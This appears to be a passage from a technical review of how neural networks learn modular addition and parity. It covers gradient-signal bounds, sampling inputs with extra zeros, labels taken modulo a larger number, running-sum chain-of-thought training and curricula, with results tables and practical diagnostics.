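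The method also works for parities that leave out a fixed number of bits, although the required width grows with that number. It depends on the weights having equal size. Abbe and colleagues also show that, with the hinge loss and both layers trained, the full parity remains learnable if each weight gets a Gaussian perturbation of at most order 1/n. With purely Gaussian weights, the correlation loss and noisy full gradients, they prove that ReLU networks of polynomial size do no better than chance on any parity of at least half the bits. They also expect training to fail when the perturbation is a large enough constant.

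Their experiments used a deeper network, with hidden layers of 512, 512 and 64 ReLU neurons, and trained all layers by stochastic gradient descent. On the full parity of 50 bits, test accuracy fell as the perturbation grew. The network still learned somewhat at standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2, but not for longer inputs. Other discrete initializations also failed, including +1 and −1 with some weights set to 0, and weights drawn from −2, −1, 1 and 2. Coin-flip weights therefore suit the full parity specifically and are not a general remedy.

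### Adding one-hot numbers with an odd modulus

For an odd modulus p and one-hot inputs, the sum with all coefficients equal to 1 belongs to a large class of functions that are equally hard for gradient descent to learn. Suppose each operand has its own tables and all table entries start as independent draws from the same distribution. Multiplying operand s by a nonzero coefficient cₛ only reorders the entries in its tables, and the reordered starting weights are exactly as likely as the original ones. Gradient descent therefore has the same chance of learning a₁ + … + aₖ as of learning any of the (p − 1)^k sums c₁a₁ + … + cₖaₖ with nonzero coefficients.

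Abbe and Sandon describe a related task, in which a network checks one digit of a long sum without being given the digit that each symbol stands for. They expect it to be about as hard as parity if the starting weights don't encode what the digits mean.

Combining the symmetry with the earlier variance bound gives a result for plain addition, which is not in these papers. On average over the starting weights, the squared length of the part of the first gradient that depends on the target is at most G²/(p − 1)^k. For p = 23 this gives:

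| Operands k | Largest typical size of the useful part |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | G/22 |
| 3 | G/103 |
| 4 | G/484 |
| 5 | G/2,270 |
| 10 | G/5,200,000 |

The comparison with a run on uninformative labels extends this to later steps, as long as training uses full gradients with some added noise.

For p = 2, the bound is G² for any number of bits, so it does not rule out success with coin-flip weights. For p = 3, the divisor is already 2^k, and coin-flip tables don't help because they also treat all three values alike.

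The bound is consistent with the successful training runs on five operands modulo 23. Li and colleagues used about 3.2 million examples, half of all possible inputs, so the sampling noise was about G/1,800, close to the largest signal the bound allows. They may have needed that many examples to make the signal detectable, even though far fewer determine the answer.

Most of this argument doesn't apply to networks with shared embeddings. If all positions use the same tables, reordering their entries gives every operand the same coefficient, which leaves only p − 1 functions for any k. The sine networks that learned sums of up to 19 numbers from 8,000 examples had shared tables. Their training set also included sums of two and three numbers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the shared tables or the short sums helped more.

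### The first signal in a power network

Marchetti and colleagues analyse the start of training in more detail for networks with the activation z^k. While the weights are tiny, each neuron turns towards the direction that correlates best with the target. As with the average lead, only the product of all k table entries contributes to this correlation, so terms with fewer operands don't guide early training.

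This result implies that the signal shrinks as k grows. The correlation between the target and a neuron with random Gaussian weights is typically about √(2^(k−1)/p^k) times that of the best neuron of the same length. For p = 23, this ratio is about 6% for two operands, 1.8% for three, 0.5% for four and 0.16% for five.

Second, small weights multiply. The product of k table entries and an output weight scales as the (k + 1)-th power of the neuron's length r, so r grows at a rate of A·r^k, where A depends on the neuron's direction. If A stayed constant, a neuron starting at length r₀ would take a time of about

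1/((k − 1) · A · r₀^(k−1))

to become large. With r₀ = 0.1, this is 10/A for two operands, 50/A for three and 2,500/A for five. Larger starting weights shorten the wait, but they also move training away from the limit in which the theory holds.

Marchetti and colleagues remove this delay from their theorem by giving each neuron a learning rate proportional to r^(1−k), which exactly offsets the slower learning of small neurons. Their result therefore predicts the order in which a network learns its features, but not how many steps ordinary gradient descent takes to learn them.

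### Is exponential width the same difficulty?

Li and colleagues connect their theorem on width to the hardness of parity. They note that the sum becomes parity when p = 2 and that sparse parity is hard in the SQ model. Their own network needs a number of neurons exponential in k, which they say "well aligns with existing works".

The match is weaker than it sounds. Their theorem assumes p > 2 and gives a width that is *sufficient*, not necessary. The exponential lower bound that does exist, from the Waring rank, belongs to the activation z^k and not to parity. The SQ results, for their part, concern the search for unknown positions, while in the sum every operand counts. For 20 bits, the various quantities are far apart:

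| Quantity | Value for 20 bits |
| --- | --- |
| ReLU neurons that represent the full parity | 21 |
| Neurons with the activation z^20 that represent it | 524,288 |
| Li and colleagues' formula with p = 2 (outside the theorem) | about 275 billion |
| Examples that determine an unknown parity by elimination | about 30 |
| Typical share of the gradient that depends on an unknown parity | at most 1/1,024 |

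For the full parity, too, ReLU networks of modest width can represent the function, but noisy gradient descent from Gaussian starting weights provably fails to learn it. If the starting weights are set by coin flips instead, the same kind of network provably learns it in one step. A lower bound on width can't explain this difference, because only the starting weights have changed.

Li and colleagues also cite *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (Daniely and Malach, 2020) for the claim that learning a sparse parity takes a number of neurons or training steps exponential in k. But that paper's main result is that, for certain input distributions, gradient descent on a two-layer network learns sparse parities, while linear methods on fixed features can't do so efficiently.

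That contrast is also the best argument for a link between width and training. If the hidden neurons barely move, as in the early kernel phase, the network can only combine the features it started with, and it may need exponentially many of them to make up for the features it doesn't learn. This reason for exponential width no longer applies once the hidden neurons learn.

Experiments with sparse parity show that training can find the relevant bits, but only after many steps. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak and colleagues (2022) trained a variety of standard networks on the parity of k unknown bits among n. The networks succeeded after roughly n^O(k) steps, close to the SQ limit. The loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly, although the weights on the relevant bits had been growing all along. Abbe and colleagues cite a later proof that, for a fixed k, n^(k−1)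 examples are enough for gradient training, up to logarithmic factors.

These requirements grow exponentially with k, but the base is n, the total number of bits. With k = 4, increasing n from 50 to 500 raises n^(k−1) from 125,000 to 125 million. Representing the parity takes eight z⁴ neurons in both cases.

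## Training methods that reach dozens of operands

*Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization* (Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues, 2025) surveys earlier attempts to train networks on modular addition and lists none with more than six operands or a modulus above 1,000. The largest modulus and the largest number of operands come from different papers. The network with modulus 1,000 added two numbers, with 73% accuracy. The six-operand entry cites *Grokking Modular Polynomials* and may describe hand-written weights, since the trained network in that paper added four numbers.

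Saxena and colleagues trained transformers to add 128 numbers modulo 974,269 to within a small tolerance. Their motivation was attacking encryption based on learning with errors. Plain training stalls on such sums because the gradient contains little information about the target. The methods that get further all include some easier problems in training: sums with fewer operands, sums that wrap around the modulus less often, or sums with the intermediate results written out.

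### Training on inputs with many zeros

Saxena and colleagues used a four-layer transformer with an angular embedding, which represents each number a as the point (cos(2πa/p), sin(2πa/p)) on a circle. The network also outputs a point, whose angle gives the answer. The embedding supplies the frequency-1 wave that networks with one-hot inputs have to learn, but the network still has to combine k rotations into one.

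To create a training input, they first draw the number z of entries to fill, from 1 to k, with probability proportional to

1/√(k − z + 1).

They fill z randomly chosen positions with uniform random numbers and set the others to 0. One sentence in the paper calls z the number of zeros, but that would reverse the bias the rest of the paper describes. For k = 16, this rule fills all 16 positions 15% of the time and at most four positions, leaving at least 12 zeros, 16% of the time. With uniform inputs and p = 257, an input with 12 or more zeros would occur about twice in 10^26 draws.

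The test inputs were uniform. For 16 operands and p = 257, 99.8% of predictions differed from the correct answer by at most 0.5% of p. The same network trained on uniform inputs scored 1.2%, and guessing would score 1%. The next table gives the results for p = 257, 3,329, 42,899 and 974,269, after training on 10 million distinct examples, each used about ten times.

| Operands k | Within 0.5% of p | Within 1% of p |
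| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 99.7–99.8% | 100% |
| 32 | 99.4–99.5% | 100% |
| 64 | 97.4–98.9% | 99.4% |
| 128 | 92.9–96.1% | 97.4–98.2% |
| 256 | not reported | 90.4–92.7% |

These figures measure accuracy to within 0.5% of p, not exact accuracy. For p = 974,269, this tolerance accepts 9,743 different answers. On the circle, the tolerance is 1.8° in either direction for every modulus, which helps explain why the results hardly depend on p.

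Uniform inputs do work for shorter sums, at a growing cost. For p = 3,329, Saxena and colleagues counted the examples needed to reach 90% test accuracy and a loss below 0.005:

| Operands k | Uniform inputs | Extra zeros, same settings | Extra zeros, best settings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 4.5 million | 4.1 million | 0.6 million |
| 9 | 7.1 million | 1.9 million | 0.45 million |
| 12 | 12.85 million | 2.6 million | 0.95 million |
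| 15 | 51.1 million | 8.15 million | 1.3 million |
| 18 | never | 9.35 million | 1.75 million |

They conclude that the requirement grows exponentially with length for uniform inputs and linearly for inputs with extra zeros. Five lengths are too few to establish either rate, but the gap clearly widens. Part of the gap comes from tuning, as the last two columns show.

Filling the spare positions with another fixed number instead of 0, such as 160 for p = 257, worked about as well. The benefit seems to come from varying fewer operands in some examples, which trains the network on short sums as well as long ones. During training on 64 operands, accuracy rose first on inputs with few nonzero entries and later on inputs with more.

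### Keeping the output away from the centre of the circle

A network that can't yet distinguish the answers minimizes its average squared error by outputting the centre of the circle. If it always outputs the same point at distance r from the centre, that error is 1 + r², which is smallest at r = 0. The centre has no angle, so a network that collapses to it gives no usable answer.

Saxena and colleagues therefore add the term

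α · (r² + 1/r²), with α = 0.0001,

which grows without limit as r approaches 0 and is smallest on the circle itself, at r = 1. It doesn't tell the network which way to point. For a network that is still guessing, the total loss is now smallest at r ≈ 0.1, so the output keeps a direction that later training can correct.

For plain addition, the term made little difference at the lengths tested. For 32 operands, accuracy within 0.5% was 99.4–99.5% with the term and 98.9–99.6% without it. The term mattered more when the network had to add an unknown subset of its inputs, a problem much closer to sparse parity. With six relevant operands among 64, and α raised to 0.01, the network identified the subset in 15–20% of runs. Without the term, it did so in none of the 20 runs for any modulus.

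### Do the extra zeros cause errors?

Kikuchi, Masuya and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus*, object that extra zeros make the training inputs differ from the test inputs, a mismatch known as covariate shift. Suppose a network's training error is at most δ, but its average error on inputs without any zeros is at least ε. They prove that

test error − training error ≥ ε · (1 − 1/p)^k − δ.

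The factor (1 − 1/p)^k is the probability that k uniformly random operands include no zeros. It is 0.70 for 8 operands and p = 23, and 0.75 for 32 operands and p = 113. For a large modulus, nearly all test inputs contain no zeros, so a network that fails on those inputs has low test accuracy.

The bound assumes this failure, however, and doesn't show that training with extra zeros causes it. A limit in the other direction follows from the sampling rule, though neither paper gives it. The rule fills every position with probability 1/C, where

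C = 1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√k,

and such an input is exactly uniform. The test error is therefore at most C times the error on *new* inputs drawn by the training rule. C is 4.4 for 8 operands, 6.7 for 16 and 21 for 128. If the network gets 0.1% of new sparse-rule inputs wrong at k = 128, it gets at most 2.1% of uniform inputs wrong.

Medvedev, Attias and colleagues (2026) argue in *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning* that training on a well-chosen distribution can make learning easier than training on the test distribution. Pérez-Guijarro (2025), in *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing*, proves that such cases exist even for the best efficient learner, if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert). His examples are artificial because the special training inputs reveal a key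 to the function. The evidence for long modular sums is more direct, since the same network learned when its training data included extra zeros and scored at chance without them. Kikuchi and colleagues accept that training needs easier problems and look for a way to provide them without changing the inputs.

### Asking for the sum modulo Kp

Their method instead changes some of the labels. With probability r, the label is the sum modulo Kp rather than modulo p, where K is a small whole number. The operands still run from 0 to p − 1.

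With eight operands, p = 31 and K = 5, the ordinary sum is at most 240, so it wraps up to seven times modulo 31 but at most once modulo 155. A sum of 200 has the label 14 modulo 31 and 45 modulo 155. The input doesn't indicate which modulus the label uses, so the network needs 155 logits and learns to give weight to both answers. At test time, only the logits for 0 to 30 count, which rules out 45 and leaves 14. With the angular embedding, the network instead receives and outputs points on two circles, one for each modulus.

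This method needs the ordinary sum of every training example, or at least the number of wraps, while training with extra zeros needs only the remainder. The labels modulo Kp therefore contain extra information, and the second circle also adds information to the inputs.

Kikuchi and colleagues attribute the benefit to a lower average number of wraps. For long sums, extra zeros reduce this average to about two thirds of its original value, and the larger modulus reduces it to a fraction 1 − r + r/K. But the settings they selected by grid search give fractions from 0.65 to 0.93, with no clear pattern in k or p, so the average number of wraps is at best part of the explanation.

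The comparison used a four-layer encoder, no dropout and ten passes through the training set. The table gives *exact* accuracy on a million uniformly sampled inputs. A token embedding gives each number its own learned vector, much as with one-hot inputs.

| Embedding | k | p | 100,000 examples: Kp / zeros | 1 million examples: Kp / zeros |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token | 8 | 31 | 89.1% / 3.2% | 99.4% / 98.6% |
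| Token | 8 | 97 | 13.9% / 0.9% | 90.1% / 74.9% |
| Token | 8 | 257 | 1.0% / 0.5% | 34.0% / 0.5% |
| Token | 32 | 31 | 33.1% / 2.9% | 96.5% / 38.7% |
| Angular | 16 | 257 | 93.0% / 11.8% | 99.4% / 63.8% |
| Angular | 64 | 97 | 83.2% / 0.9% | 97.4% / 58.7% |
| Angular | 64 | 257 | 43.2% / 0.3% | 81.1% / 23.4% |

The 3.2% in the first row is what guessing would give. Using the larger modulus improves accuracy in every row, but with the token embedding this accuracy also falls steeply as p grows, from 89.1% to 1.0% for eight operands. Accuracy for large p is much higher with the angular embedding, probably because it encodes from the start which numbers are neighbours.

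For larger problems they report accuracy within 5% of p, where guessing scores 10%. These are the results for p = 974,269 with the angular embedding:

| Operands k | 1 million examples: Kp / zeros | 10 million examples: Kp / zeros |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 100.0% / 93.2% | 100.0% / 99.9% |
| 32 | 97.8% / 79.9% | 100.0% / 99.5% |
| 64 | 97.8% / 55.8% | 100.0% / 98.5% |
| 128 | 97.0% / 9.5% | 100.0% / 93.9% |

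The paper's abstract gives the figures 97.0%, 9.5% and 93.9% for 64 operands and a tenth of the data, but its results table gives them for 128 operands, as here. Accuracy depends heavily on the tolerance. For 64 operands, p = 257 and a million examples, the larger modulus gave 98.1% within 5% but only 81.1% exactly.

### How fair is the comparison?

The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the number of examples from that of the number of training steps. Ten passes through 100,000 examples in batches of 250 make only 4,000 steps. Saxena and colleagues trained for 400,000 steps, and with 100,000 distinct examples their method reached 99.3% accuracy within a 0.5% tolerance for 16 operands and 86.1% for 128. At least part of the failure with 100,000 examples therefore seems to come from too few steps rather than too little data.

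The rerun of the older method also performed worse than the original. With 128 operands and 10 million examples, 93–94% of its predictions were within 0.05p of the correct answer, while Saxena and colleagues had reported 97–98% within 0.01p.

Accuracy also depends on the architecture. Kikuchi and colleagues tested 16 variants of the network on eight operands with p = 97 and the token embedding. The larger-modulus method did better than the extra-zeros method in 14 of them, and its accuracy varied less, from 14% to 93% compared with 0.9% to 98.5%. But the extra-zeros method reached the two highest accuracies of all in the other two variants. With 10% dropout, default starting weights and normalisation before each sub-layer, it reached 97.2%, compared with 17.5% for the larger-modulus method. Removing the bias terms as well changed these to 98.5% and 14.2%. Dropout lowered the accuracy of the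 larger-modulus method in every variant, so the main comparison, which used no dropout, suited that method.

### Writing out the running sum

In chain-of-thought training, a model writes out intermediate results before its answer. For modular addition, these can be the running sums, so each step adds only two numbers. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained four-layer transformers on sums of 15 to 25 numbers with small moduli. Training succeeded with the running sums but failed with the final answer alone.

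Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, show why intermediate results help a transformer learn the parity of k bits whose positions among d input bits are unknown. They write each bit as +1 or −1 and arrange the k bits as the leaves of a binary tree, where every other node is the product of two earlier values. A one-layer transformer has to learn which two values to combine at each node, and a fixed function then turns their average into their product.

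At the start, attention is uniform over all earlier values. The product of a node's correct pair equals the node's value on every example, while other combinations match it only by chance. With somewhat more than d² examples, the gradient distinguishes the correct pair from the others, and one gradient step is enough to learn every node. For 64 bits and k = 32, each node has at most a few thousand candidate pairs, compared with 1.8 × 10^18 candidate sets for the whole parity.

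The proof relies on *teacher forcing*, which means the model receives the correct earlier values during training instead of its own predictions. In an experiment of that size with 100,000 examples, a model trained only on the final answer stopped improving almost immediately, while one trained with teacher forcing solved the task. A third model was trained on the intermediate values but had to use its own predictions as inputs. It learned many of the early nodes, but its final answers were never better than guessing because errors passed up the tree. Blocking later nodes until the earlier ones gave informative outputs fixed this.

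Computing the intermediate labels for a hidden parity requires knowing which bits are relevant, so providing those labels reveals much of the secret. Plain addition uses every operand, so anyone who can generate the examples can also generate the running sums.

The disadvantage is that the model must also write out the steps when it is used. Tsilivis and colleagues removed the steps from the training data one at a time, starting with the earliest, until the model answered directly. This often worked, in some cases even with a single layer, and wider networks succeeded more often than deeper ones of the same size. Training succeeded less often for the prime moduli 11 and 13 than for the composite moduli 14, 15 and 16. This may be because a composite modulus splits into smaller ones. For example, the sums modulo 3 and modulo 5 determine the sum modulo 15. The models that answered directly were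 less reliable on inputs whose total was unusually high or low.

### Easy examples first, or all at once?

Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, studied when the order of the examples matters. Their data for sparse parity mixes uniform inputs with a fraction ρ of sparse ones, in which nearly all bits are +1. Sparse inputs are informative because if only one bit is −1, the label is −1 exactly when that bit belongs to the parity. If every bit has mean μ and the parity contains k bits, the covariance between a bit and the label is μ^(k−1) − μ^(k+1) for a relevant bit and 0 for an irrelevant one. Uniform inputs have μ = 0, so both covariances are 0 when k is at least 2.

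If sparse inputs are very rare, a curriculum that starts with them lets a network learn the parity of k bits among d in about d steps. Abbe and colleagues prove that a network of similar size, trained with noisy gradients on the same data in random order, needs more steps when k is at least 6. In their experiments with a parity of 5 bits among 100, the number of steps rose as sparse inputs became rarer, but only without the curriculum. When half the inputs were sparse, training with the curriculum was slightly worse than training without it.

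This fits the results for modular addition. The sampling rule of Saxena and colleagues leaves at least half the positions empty in about a third of inputs, so every batch contains easy sums. They compared it with a curriculum that began with such inputs, and the two did equally well for 16 operands. For 128 operands, the fixed sampling rule averaged 92–96% accuracy within a 0.5% tolerance over eight runs, while the curriculum averaged 77–85% and varied far more between runs. Tsilivis and colleagues found that training on a single mixture of long and short chains of thought, with a hint about the length of the answer, could replace removing the chains step by step. The model could then either answer directly or write out every step.

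### Choosing a method and recognising failure

The choice depends mainly on what the training data can include:

- If the model may write out its work, train it on running sums with teacher forcing. This turns a long sum into a series of two-operand sums.
- If it must answer directly and the ordinary sums are known, use the larger modulus with an angular embedding and no dropout. Values of K from 4 to 9 and of r from 0.1 to 0.4 are a reasonable range to search.
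- If only the remainders are known but the inputs can be chosen, mix in inputs with many zeros. Allow many training steps, and try several starting weights and dropout rates.

A flat training loss means the network has found no usable signal. With a token embedding and ordinary labels, the loss stays near ln p, which is 3.4 for p = 31. With an angular embedding, the squared error stays near 1 and the outputs gather at the centre of the circle. Easier examples or intermediate labels are a better remedy than a larger network, which may not help. Adding layers didn't help in Kim and Suzuki's parity experiment.

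The other common failure is high training accuracy with poor accuracy on dense inputs, meaning those with few or no zeros. At k = 128, the rule for adding zeros fills every position in only 4.7% of inputs, so a network can reach 95% accuracy on the training mixture and still get every uniform input wrong. Testing the network on new inputs grouped by their number of nonzero entries can reveal the cause. If accuracy is poor in every group, the network has probably memorised its training set and needs more distinct examples. If accuracy drops only as the number of nonzero entries rises, the network needs longer training or a larger share of dense inputs. In Saxena and colleagues' experiments at k = 128 and p = 257, 92.7% of predictions had errors within 0.5% of p when every number of nonzero entries was equally likely, compared with 96.1% under the rule that favours fuller inputs.
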